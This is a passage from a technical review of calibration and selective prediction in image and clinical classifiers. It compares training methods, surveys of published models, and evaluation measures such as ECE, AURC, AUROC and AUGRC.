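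The evidence better fits the explanation that these losses lower confidence more on right predictions than on wrong ones. For label smoothing, the gradient analysis shows how this could happen, and the larger top logits of wrong predictions support it. The analysis doesn't automatically extend to mixup, which changes the images as well as the labels, or to focal loss, whose gradient has a different form.

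The success of normalisation also means that much of the information about which predictions are likely to be wrong remains in the logits after label smoothing, but the MSP does not capture it.

Training that improves calibration can also leave selective prediction almost unchanged. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, giving rare clinical conditions more weight in the training loss consistently reduced the calibration error on their positive cases, but the average gains in selective performance were small and rarely statistically significant. Some training methods improve both. Zhu and colleagues lowered ECE and raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by steering training towards flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss.

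## Experiments with training methods meant to improve ranking

Some researchers train networks to rank or reject predictions well, without trying to make the stated probabilities accurate. In most experiments that measured both ranking and calibration, the ECE fell, whereas it should have risen if better ranking came at the expense of calibration.

Results cover both calibration error and selective prediction for correctness ranking loss, flat minima, self-adaptive training and deep ensembles. The original papers on SelectiveNet and confidence-aware contrastive learning report selective risk but no ECE. The paper on a loss derived from AURC reports ECE but no measure of selective prediction.

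### Correctness ranking loss

Ordinary training compares each prediction only with its own label. Correctness ranking loss (CRL), which Moon and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a term that compares examples with each other. During training, it tracks how often the network has classified each image correctly so far. If the network has been right about one image in 90% of the epochs (passes through the training data) and about another in only 50%, the added term penalises it for being more confident about the second image.

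By the end of training, a network often classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is a problem for methods that train a second model on the first one's mistakes, since few may remain. The record is useful even then, because it still separates images that the network learnt early from those it learnt late.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CRL lowered both AURC and ECE in all eight cases, though one of the AURC reductions was negligible. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 4.14% to 1.65%, and E-AURC fell from 0.0079 to 0.0053. The difference between AURC and E-AURC implies that the error rate rose slightly, from about 6.3% to 6.6%, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower AURC.

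### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues tested two methods that look for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights θ:

min_θ max_ε L(θ + ε)

where ε is a small change to the weights. (The full objective also penalises large weights.) Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead averages the weights from different points in training. After n sets of weights, it updates the average by

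θ_avg ← (n·θ_avg + θ) / (n + 1)

Zhu and colleagues call the combination of the two methods FMFP, for "flat minima for failure prediction". The table gives their results for ResNet110.

| Training | CIFAR-10: AURC | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-100: AURC | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.908 | 4.14% | 0.0939 | 0.850 | 15.71% |
| CRL | 0.0075 | 0.929 | 1.65% | 0.0810 | 0.863 | 10.96% |
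| SAM | 0.0053 | 0.937 | 1.86% | 0.0784 | 0.864 | 10.58% |
| SWA | 0.0064 | 0.937 | 1.33% | 0.0719 | 0.869 | 5.38% |
| FMFP | 0.0056 | 0.938 | 0.50% | 0.0695 | 0.872 | 3.41% |

Part of the improvement in AURC comes from higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, FMFP reduced the error rate from about 28% to 25%, and the fall in E-AURC accounts for only 63% of the fall in AURC. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy changed less, it accounts for 92%.

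Across the four architectures and two datasets, the three flat-minima methods lowered AURC in all 24 comparisons and ECE in 22. ECE rose from 7.19% to 7.61% for SWA with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 7.42% to 7.96% for SAM with a ConvMixer. The ConvMixer's increase is well within the variation between runs and the WideResNet's only slightly exceeds it, so these two increases are weak evidence that ranking and calibration conflict.

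Zhu and colleagues explain the better ranking in terms of the margin between the most likely class and its rivals. A change in the weights is less likely to overturn a correct prediction if the margin is large, so a flat minimum should go with large margins on correct predictions. This reasoning is incomplete, because a large margin makes a wrong prediction equally hard to overturn. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that networks at flat minima rely less on spurious features, which could otherwise make them confident about a wrong class.

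FMFP greatly lowered the confidence of wrong predictions while leaving that of correct ones about the same. This improves the ranking and reduces overconfidence. The drop in overall average confidence is larger when the network makes more errors. If average confidence on wrong predictions falls by 0.25, the overall average falls by 0.07 at a 28% error rate but by only 0.015 at a 6% error rate.

CRL and FMFP also improved ranking on corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. The average AUROC of the ResNet110 rose from 0.795 with ordinary training to 0.825 with CRL and 0.847 with FMFP. They did not report the ECE for these images.

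### SelectiveNet

A network can also learn when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes a network with three outputs. The first predicts the class, and the second is a number g between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept the prediction. The third also predicts the class, but is used only during training.

The user chooses a target coverage c before training. Let ℓ be the loss of the class prediction and φ the average of g over the training examples. The class prediction and g together minimise

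(average of g·ℓ) / φ + λ · max(0, c − φ)²

The first term is the selective risk, and the second penalises coverage below the target. Half of the total loss comes from the third output, which classifies every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction of the training set before it had learnt useful features, and might accept the wrong examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with an ordinary network that uses the MSP for rejection, both with the VGG-16 architecture. On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet lowered the selective risk from 2.89% to 2.43% at 90% coverage, and from 0.42% to 0.32% at 70%. On photographs of cats and dogs, it nearly halved the risk at 80% coverage, from 0.68% to 0.35%. On photographs of house numbers, it made no difference at 95% coverage but helped at lower coverages.

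They did not report an ECE, and there is good reason not to treat g as a probability. The earlier classifier is right on 90% of the easier half of inputs and 60% of the harder half. At a target coverage of 50%, its selective risk is lowest when g is 1 on the easier half and 0 on the harder half, but if these values were used as confidences, the ECE would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. A recalibration step could replace the 1 and the 0 with 0.9 and 0.6 without changing which inputs the network accepts.

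The loss rewards separating inputs at only one coverage, so a network trained for one target may do worse at another. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for 90% coverage had a risk of 0.51% at 70% coverage, while the one trained for 70% had a risk of 0.32%. The network trained for 90% also did worse there than the ordinary network's MSP. The differences were usually small when the two coverages were close.

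Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a "calibration" step that adjusts coverage, not probabilities. A network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80% of the test images when the threshold on g was 0.5, so they used unlabelled images to choose a new threshold.

### Self-adaptive training

Self-adaptive training adds an extra "abstain" class and gradually replaces the training labels with the network's own predictions. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, describe its loss for an example with true class y as

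−t_y log p_y − (1 − t_y) log p_abstain

where p_y and p_abstain are the network's probabilities for the true class and for abstaining. The target t_y begins at 1, which makes this the ordinary log loss. Later in training, the method updates the target with a momentum m, for which Wu and colleagues used 0.9 on CIFAR-100:

t_y ← m·t_y + (1 − m)·p_y

If the network keeps giving the true class a probability of only 0.2, the target falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.48 and the abstention option a probability of 0.52. Training therefore no longer requires high confidence on hard or mislabelled examples.

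This plausibly helps both measures, since forcing a network to fit such examples makes it overconfident and makes the difficult ones harder to identify. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, self-adaptive training improved both ECE and E-AURC on all three architectures.

The MSP can be a better score for rejection than the abstain output, even in a network trained to abstain. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a network with self-adaptive training had a selective risk at 50% coverage of 4.32% using the abstain output and 4.10% using the MSP. An ordinary network's MSP gave 4.36%. The gap was larger for Deep Gamblers, another method with an abstain class, which had a risk of 5.48% using the abstain output and 4.40% using the MSP. Feng and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier. This pattern suggests that the training helps mainly by improving the classifier and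 its class probabilities.

Feng and colleagues also added a term that rewards the network for more confident predictions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, with the MSP as the score, the term lowered the risk at 50% coverage only from 4.10% to 4.08%. Such a term could easily worsen overconfidence, but Wu and colleagues did not measure the ECE.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks that have the same design but start training from different random weights. Geifman and El-Yaniv cite earlier evidence that ensembles of 2 to 15 networks can reject errors better than a single network's maximum softmax probability (MSP).

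Averaging improves the ranking when the members disagree more often on inputs they get wrong. If five members all give "cat" a probability of 0.98, the ensemble's confidence is also 0.98. If three of them predict "cat" and the other two predict "dog" with the same confidence, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" drops to about 0.59.

The effect of ensembling on calibration depends on how confident the members are. The largest average probability cannot exceed the average of the members' largest probabilities, so an ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average, but it is usually more accurate. If the members have an accuracy of 75% and an average confidence of 80%, an ensemble with 78% accuracy and 77% confidence reduces the overall gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 points to 1. But if the members' average confidence already matches their accuracy of 75%, an ensemble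 with 78% accuracy must be underconfident, with an ECE of at least 3%.

Rabanser and Papernot's ensembles improved both calibration and selective prediction on CIFAR-100, where the single networks had substantial calibration errors. When the individual networks were well calibrated, ensembling could raise the ECE even as it improved selective prediction, but temperature scaling the ensemble afterwards could correct its underconfidence.

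### Confidence-aware contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give related examples similar internal features and unrelated examples different ones. Wu and colleagues adapted it so that the features distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. For an image of a cat, the related examples are other cat images that the network has classified correctly, and the unrelated examples are images of other things that it has mistaken for cats.

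Let z be the image's features, scaled to length 1, so that z·z′ measures its similarity to another image on a scale from −1 to 1. For one related example z_p, the added loss is

−MSP · log( exp(z·z_p/τ) / (exp(z·z_p/τ) + Σ_n exp(z·z_n/τ)) )

The sum runs over the unrelated examples z_n, and τ is 0.1. The method averages this loss over the related examples and adds a multiple of the average to the ordinary log loss. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to a related example and 0.7 to a single unrelated one, the logarithmic part of the loss is 0.13. It rises to 0.69 if both similarities are 0.9. The factor MSP makes the penalty larger for confident predictions, where features that resemble those of mistakes are most harmful.

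Wu and colleagues measured the selective risk of VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, using the ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score for rejection. They also trained networks with several losses meant to improve calibration.

| Training | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.19% | 4.36% | 0.58% |
| Contrastive | 26.55% | 3.95% | 0.36% |
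| Soft ECE penalty | 26.81% | 4.51% | 2.85% |
| MMCE penalty | 27.14% | 4.32% | 2.20% |
| Focal loss | 28.08% | 5.69% | 5.05% |

The calibration penalties did little harm at 50% coverage but a great deal at 10%. At 10% coverage, each network classified only the 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images it was most confident about. The network trained with focal loss made about 50 mistakes, compared with about 6 for the ordinary network. Zhu and colleagues found that focal loss changed AUROC only slightly, but they used different networks, and AUROC is also insensitive to a few dozen very confident mistakes among nearly 3,000.

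Wu and colleagues did not report the ECE of any of these networks, so the comparison does not show whether the losses meant to calibrate them did so, or whether contrastive training harmed calibration.

Some of the method's advantage comes from higher accuracy. On ImageNet, the contrastive network had a risk of 4.79% at 50% coverage, against 5.57% for self-adaptive training with the extra confidence term, but it was also about one percentage point more accurate at full coverage. When Wu and colleagues used a version of the network from an earlier epoch, with almost the same accuracy as self-adaptive training, the risk at 50% coverage was 5.33%, which left about a third of the original advantage.

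### AURC as a training loss

A more direct approach is to train on AURC itself. AURC averages the selective risk over thresholds placed at the inputs' own scores. An input with score s counts towards the selective risk at every threshold up to s. If a share t of inputs falls below a threshold, the network accepts a share 1 − t, so an accepted input with loss ℓ contributes ℓ/(1 − t). Adding up these contributions from t = 0 to t = G(s), where G(s) is the share of inputs with confidence at most s, gives

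AURC = E[−ln(1 − G(s)) · ℓ]

For evaluation, ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For training, it can be the log loss, which changes smoothly. Zhou and colleagues tested this loss and a modified version that limits the largest weights. Their version averages only over thresholds below a chosen value τ, which makes the weight

−ln(1 − G(s)) / G(τ) if s < τ

−ln(1 − G(τ)) / G(τ) if s ≥ τ

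For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, τ was set so that 88% of examples had confidence below it. Without the constant factor 1/G(τ), the weight reaches 2.1 at the 88th percentile of confidence and stays there, whereas the weight in the full AURC rises to 4.6 at the 99th percentile.

Zhou and colleagues' loss gives the least confident examples the least weight, whereas focal loss gives them the most. Zhou and colleagues describe their loss as focusing on the low-confidence region, which is true of its thresholds but not of its weights.

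The loss also affects the ranking through G(s). If an example's confidence drops, its weight drops too, which reduces the total loss most for examples with a high ℓ. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving badly classified examples down the ranking. Zhou and colleagues replace G with a smooth approximation, computed from bins of confidence, so that gradient descent can do this.

Above τ, however, the weight is constant and the incentive disappears. Zhou and colleagues argue that the order of very confident examples is mostly not meaningful. But this order matters most for selective prediction at low coverage, because a few confident mistakes can determine whether a user can reach a 1% error rate.

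They compared both versions with ordinary training on ten combinations of network and dataset, of which the table gives five.

| Network and dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, full AURC | ECE, capped | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 3.00% | 2.53% | 1.69% | 94.51% | 92.52% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.99% | 1.88% | 1.54% | 95.88% | 95.32% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 7.18% | 8.43% | 2.44% | 74.37% | 74.69% |
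| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 5.40% | 4.75% | 4.47% | 78.68% | 79.85% |
| ViT-Small, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.65% | 1.44% | 1.44% | 82.94% | 83.59% |

The capped loss lowered the ECE in all ten cases, and the full AURC loss lowered it in eight. One of the two exceptions was the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, which was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.4 for calibration. This is likely because the full AURC loss gives very high weight to examples the network already classifies with high confidence, and the log loss keeps rewarding more extreme logits on them.

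Accuracy fell in seven of the ten cases, including all four on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet50's error rate rose by more than a third, from 5.49% to 7.48%. Accuracy may have fallen because the training gives low weight to the examples the network is least confident about, which are often the ones it has yet to learn.

Temperature scaling takes less computation than training with the capped loss, and it sometimes gives a lower ECE. Zhou and colleagues also measured the ECE using bins with equal numbers of predictions. On this measure, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 from 7.15% to 1.73%. The network trained with the capped loss had an ECE of 2.96%, or 2.32% after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, the capped loss did better, with an ECE of 1.35% before scaling, compared with 2.60% for the ordinary network after scaling.

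Neither the main results nor the appendix includes AURC or selective risk for the trained networks. The experiments therefore show that a loss derived from selective prediction can improve calibration, but not that it improves selective prediction. The omission is serious because accuracy fell. Even with an ideal ranking, the ResNet50's AURC on CIFAR-10 would have risen from 0.0015 to 0.0029, so its E-AURC would have to fall by more than 0.0013 for its overall AURC to improve.

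### Training for refinement and calibrating afterwards

Developers often stop training at the epoch with the lowest loss on validation data. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, the part that remains after perfect recalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors can reach their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss may minimise neither.

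One experiment tracked calibration error and refinement error while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the total loss did. The calibration error must have been higher at that later epoch than when the total loss was lowest, since the total loss had risen even though the refinement error had fallen.

Berta and colleagues suggest that calibration typically worsens once a network separates the classes well in its training data, because the network can then lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. This confidence is excessive on new data, even though the network may still be learning to distinguish the classes better.

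The following invented figures illustrate the choice between two epochs:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss | Log loss after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Ordinary early stopping would choose epoch 100, because its log loss is lower. But a developer who plans to recalibrate the network should choose epoch 200, because recalibration can remove the larger calibration error there but not the extra refinement error at epoch 100.

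To find the better epoch, a developer has to estimate the refinement error during training. Berta and colleagues prove that it equals the lowest loss obtainable by applying any function g to the network's output probabilities:

refinement error of f = min_g loss(g ∘ f)

A search over all functions would overfit the validation data, so they use temperature scaling instead. Their recipe has three steps:

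1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation data and record the log loss after scaling.
2. Keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest.
3. Apply temperature scaling to that network.

Tests of the recipe used a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on three image datasets, with ten training runs on each. Temperature scaling lowered the test log loss of networks chosen by ordinary early stopping, and choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling lowered it further. Choosing by validation accuracy was less reliable. The recipe also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results were less clear on smaller ones.

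These experiments measured log loss, not AURC. A lower refinement error usually suggests a more informative score, but refinement error depends on the probabilities of all classes. A network could reduce it by distinguishing better between unlikely classes, without improving how its MSPs rank predictions.

Zhu and colleagues did track a ranking measure, AUROC, during training. In a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it declined in the last phase of training while accuracy was still rising, which they call "reliable overfitting". Stopping earlier gave a higher AUROC but a much less accurate network, whereas the flat-minima methods largely prevented the decline. Because refinement error also reflects accuracy, it can reach its minimum at a different point in training from the AUROC peak.

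The connection to ranking is exact in a simple model that Berta and colleagues analyse. Two equally common classes have normally distributed features with opposite means and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights w gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)), and w* denotes the weights that give the true probabilities. Two quantities describe the classifier:

- Its confidence level, ‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw), grows with the length of w.
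- Its expertise, a = wᵀΣw* / ‖w‖_Σ, depends only on the direction of w.

The refinement error and the error rate both depend only on a. The error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −a/2. The classifier is calibrated when its confidence level equals a. For example, an expertise a of 2.56 gives an error rate of 10%. If the confidence level is 5.12, the classifier is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 removes all of its calibration error.

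In this model, a classifier with higher expertise also has lower selective risk at every coverage below 100%, because adding random noise to its score produces a score exactly as informative as the worse classifier's. Temperature scaling changes the length of w but not its direction, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Berta and colleagues then examined logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty strength with the lowest refinement error differed from the one with the lowest calibration error. Choosing a single strength by total loss compromises between the two, but a developer can minimise both by choosing the strength with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the weights.

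## Surveys of many trained image and clinical classifiers

Many developers choose a classifier that someone else has already trained. They need to know whether the published models with the lowest calibration error are also the best at giving wrong predictions lower confidence than correct ones. Researchers have studied this by measuring many trained models without changing them.

### 523 ImageNet classifiers

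Galil and colleagues took their 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, Torchvision and Timm. They used the MSP as the confidence score and computed ECE with 15 bins. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

They compared the two measures by their Spearman correlation, which depends only on how each measure orders the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because low ECE and high AUROC are good, a negative correlation means that good calibration and good ranking tend to occur together. Across all 523 models, the correlation was −0.44, a loose tendency in which the models' order on one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in their order on the other.

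The correlation between how well models ranked their errors and their calibration error varied widely between model families. It was −0.74 for 33 ResNets but +0.76 for 28 XCiTs, a type of vision transformer, trained without distillation. Among these XCiTs, models that ranked their errors better were generally worse calibrated.

A correlation across all models can have the opposite sign to the correlation within every family. Here is an invented example:

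| Family | ECE of its three models | AUROC of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1%, 2%, 3% | 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 |
| Y | 6%, 7%, 8% | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 |

Within each family, models with higher ECE always have higher AUROC, so the correlation is +1. Across all six models it is −0.54, because every model in family X has lower ECE and higher AUROC than every model in family Y. Differences between families probably also contribute to the −0.44. One group of vision transformers did very well on both measures, while the EfficientNet-V2 and GENet families tended to do badly on both.

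Across the whole collection, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with AUROC (0.03) and ECE, but within families the correlations were often strong. In this table, a positive number means that the more accurate models in a family were also better on that measure.

| Family | Number of models | Accuracy and AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, the strong group | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
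| XCiT without distillation | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| VGG | 8 | 0.81 | −0.98 |
| BiT | 8 | −0.33 | −0.81 |

The two correlations have opposite signs in 25 of the 43 families that Galil and colleagues list. Most of these families have fewer than ten models, and 25 is not far from half, so the count is weak evidence of a general conflict. Still, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model from the same family will be better on both measures.

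ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer, had the highest AUROC, at 0.885, but the best-calibrated vision transformer was a tiny one, ViT-T/16, with an ECE of 0.54%. Within the strong group, larger models tended to rank errors better but to be less well calibrated. A developer who needs both could choose the large model and recalibrate it.

### Distillation, vision transformers and CLIP

Distillation trains a network to match the output probabilities of another network. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and training recipe, except that only one model in each pair used distillation. Such comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and it improved both AUROC and ECE more than the other training techniques they examined, including adversarial training and pretraining on a larger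 dataset.

The teacher network did not need a good ECE or AUROC, and some students did much better than their teacher on both. When the teacher was the unpruned version of a pruned student, distillation tended to improve only one of the two measures, and pruning without distillation improved neither.

Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation helps. One possible reason is that the teacher's targets vary between images, which gives the student some information about which images are hard. A blurred photograph of a cat may get a target of 0.6 for "cat" and a clear one 0.98, whereas label smoothing gives both the same target.

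The strong group of vision transformers outperformed every other architecture on both ranking and calibration, including at equal model size. Its best model could answer 47% of the images at 99% accuracy and 80% at 95% accuracy. No other kind of model could answer more than 30% at 99% accuracy.

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, was also well calibrated. It can classify images without training on ImageNet labels by converting the image and each class name into lists of numbers, measuring how similar they are, and applying a softmax to the similarities. The best-calibrated version had an added "linear probe", a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. This version's ECE of 1.3% was lower than that of 96% of the other models. The probe made calibration worse in some other versions.

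The nine CLIP models without a probe had exactly the same order by accuracy as by AUROC. Their accuracy had a correlation of −0.63 with calibration, so the models that ranked errors better were usually less well calibrated. Adding a probe, which is one simple layer, reversed this apparent conflict, and accuracy then correlated positively with both AUROC (0.88) and calibration (0.26).

### Why a survey cannot identify the cause

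The strong vision transformers came from particular training recipes, and other recipes produced much weaker ones. Galil and colleagues compared seven recipes to find the reason, but each recipe differed from the others in several ways at once.

More training data does not seem to explain this. Plex L, a large vision transformer pretrained on four billion images, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen vision transformers pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k scored higher, and one strong recipe used no pretraining.

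Galil and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models with and without pretraining, and found that AUROC differed by only 0.16 points out of 100. Their list of settings includes other differences between the training recipes, which they nonetheless describe as otherwise identical. The pretrained models used label smoothing but not mixup, the others used mixup but not label smoothing, and the loss functions differed. These differences could have cancelled out a larger effect of pretraining.

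They conclude that the only remaining possible cause is batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. The three strong recipes used 4,096, and the other four used 2,048 or fewer. But two other settings in their list separate the recipes equally well. Only the three strong recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and only the other four used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and blends their labels.

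CutMix is a plausible reason some recipes did worse, because it resembles mixup, which worsened ranking in most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Galil and colleagues dismiss advanced augmentations because some strong recipes did not use them. Augmentation therefore can't be the source of the strong results, but it could still be why the other recipes did worse.

Such a comparison can be misleading about the effect of label smoothing. When Xia and colleagues trained networks that differed only in label smoothing, it made selective prediction worse. But six of the seven recipes in this comparison used it, including all three strong ones, and the only recipe without it was among the weaker four, so these models alone could suggest that label smoothing is harmless or even helpful. The strong vision transformers might have ranked their errors even better without it.

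### Calibration and rejection for 25 clinical conditions

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* covers models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. The main model, MedFuse, combines health records collected over time with a chest X-ray and gives a separate probability for each condition. The researchers trained it on 7,841 cases and compared it with a model that used only the records, one that used only the X-rays, and two other combined models, DrFuse and MeTra.

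The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is highest at a probability of 0.5. They rejected the most uncertain cases at a range of thresholds and computed the AUROC on the rest. This is the older kind of AUROC, which measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. They call its average over thresholds the selective AUROC.

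MedFuse had an average ECE of only 2.1%, but its ECE was 49.2% for patients who had the condition and 8.9% for those who did not. The table shows results for four of the conditions.

| Condition | Patients who have it | Overall ECE | ECE on those patients | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other upper respiratory disease | 6.3% | 0.7% | 92.1% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8.0% | 0.9% | 50.6% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
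| Congestive heart failure | 31.0% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Disorders of lipid metabolism | 41.1% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Rejection improved the AUROC for the two common conditions, despite their higher overall ECE, but worsened it for the two rare conditions, whose overall ECE was below 1%. Among the models, the records-only model had the lowest average ECE, at 1.4%, but also the lowest selective AUROC, at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for MedFuse.

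The ECE on patients who had the condition, or positive-class ECE, was a better indicator of whether rejection would help. Across the 25 conditions, a higher positive-class ECE went with smaller or negative gains from rejection. The correlation was statistically significant for all three combined models and strongest for the selective version of AUPRC, which summarises how many of the patients a model flags really have the condition. The researchers conclude that calibration on the rarer class is a leading indicator of whether rejection will work.

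### Why positive-class ECE is not ordinary calibration error

A perfectly calibrated model can have a very high positive-class ECE. Suppose 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.06. Its overall ECE is 0, but it predicts "absent" with 94% confidence for every patient who has the condition, so its positive-class ECE is 94%. Its ECE on the remaining patients is 6%.

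MedFuse's results for upper respiratory disease are almost exactly like this, with an ECE of 92.1% on patients who had the disease and 5.5% on the rest. The errors in the first group are confident predictions that the disease is absent. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* attributes the high positive-class ECE to overconfidence in positive predictions, but that cannot explain it, because a positive prediction is correct for every patient in this group. A high positive-class ECE can therefore simply mean that a condition is rare and hard to detect.

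The selective AUROC also behaves unusually for rare conditions. Suppose a model gives 100 of 1,000 patients a probability of 0.4 and the other 900 a probability of 0.02, and both probabilities are accurate, so 58 patients have the condition. A rule that rejects the most uncertain 10% removes the 100 patients at highest risk, because their probability is closest to 0.5.

The table compares this model with one trained to give more weight to patients with the condition. If the extra weight multiplies the predicted odds by 16, the two probabilities become about 0.91 and 0.25, and the most uncertain predictions are now those for low-risk patients.

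| Measure | Accurate probabilities | Inflated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error rate, all patients | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Error rate after rejecting 10% | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC after rejecting 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The calibrated model is much better on error rate, and rejection cuts its errors by about two thirds. The miscalibrated model has a higher AUROC after rejection because it keeps the high-risk patients. A hospital that wants doctors to see the high-risk patients would prefer the calibrated model, since it refers all of them.

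Increasing the weight of rare positive cases in training changed the real models in a similar way. For acute cerebrovascular disease, MedFuse's selective AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.87, while its AUROC on all patients barely changed (0.86 to 0.87). Its positive-class ECE fell from 51% to 11%, but its overall ECE rose from 0.9% to 2.4%. Averaged over all conditions, the selective AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 and the overall ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%.

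These figures are weak evidence of a conflict between calibration and selective prediction, because the selective AUROC does not measure whether rejection removes errors. The correlation with positive-class ECE is also weak evidence that better calibration improves rejection, since rare conditions tend to score badly on both measures. The researchers caution that they used a single intensive-care dataset and did not establish what causes the miscalibration.

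### How AURC, AUROC and AUGRC disagree

Even for ordinary image classifiers, the choice of measure can determine which model looks better. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with ViT-B/32-SAM, a less accurate vision transformer. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the better area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because its higher accuracy at high coverage improves that score. But EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM does so at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs 95% accuracy would therefore pick the wrong model by comparing AURC.

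AUROC avoids this problem, but adding easily detected mistakes can raise it, as Jaeger and colleagues warned. Ding and colleagues made the same objection, and Galil and colleagues argued in reply that real models do not behave this way. Of the 523 models in Galil and colleagues' study, the one with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate, and AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy.

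That reply is convincing for comparisons between published models, but less so for a training method that changes which mistakes a classifier makes.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure that combines accuracy and ranking in a different way. Their "generalised risk" is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is the AUGRC. For a classifier with accuracy a,

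AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The AUGRC is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is misclassified and has the higher confidence, so lower is better. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always improves the AUGRC, but does not always improve the AURC.

AUGRC weights each error by G, the share of inputs with lower confidence, while AURC weights it by −ln(1 − G). On a test set of 10,000 images, an error on the image with the highest confidence counts as much as about 14 errors at median confidence in AURC, but only two in AUGRC.

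Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than one that used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several randomised runs of a network. But the dropout network had the better AURC.

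Four very confident errors, out of the Deep Gamblers network's 446, caused the main peaks in its risk-coverage curve up to a coverage of about 0.27. Both networks made their most confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC, the area under this curve, may magnify the effect of faulty labels.

When the labels are right, though, a user who accepts only the most confident predictions has good reason to care about even a few confident errors. AUGRC gives such errors little extra weight. For a fixed classifier, AUGRC varies only with AUROC, so the two measures always rank confidence scores identically. Both can therefore miss damage at low coverage, such as the very confident errors of Wu and colleagues' focal-loss network.

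In the stock-market example, AUGRC is 0.025 for Model A and 0.18 for Model B. Like AURC, it favours the more accurate Model A, so it doesn't settle the comparison either.

The correlation of −0.44 across the 523 classifiers likewise depends on ranking them by AUROC. Accuracy would have affected the ranking much more under AURC or AUGRC, and the correlation with ECE would then probably have been weaker, since ECE was almost unrelated to accuracy.

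### How the bins change ECE

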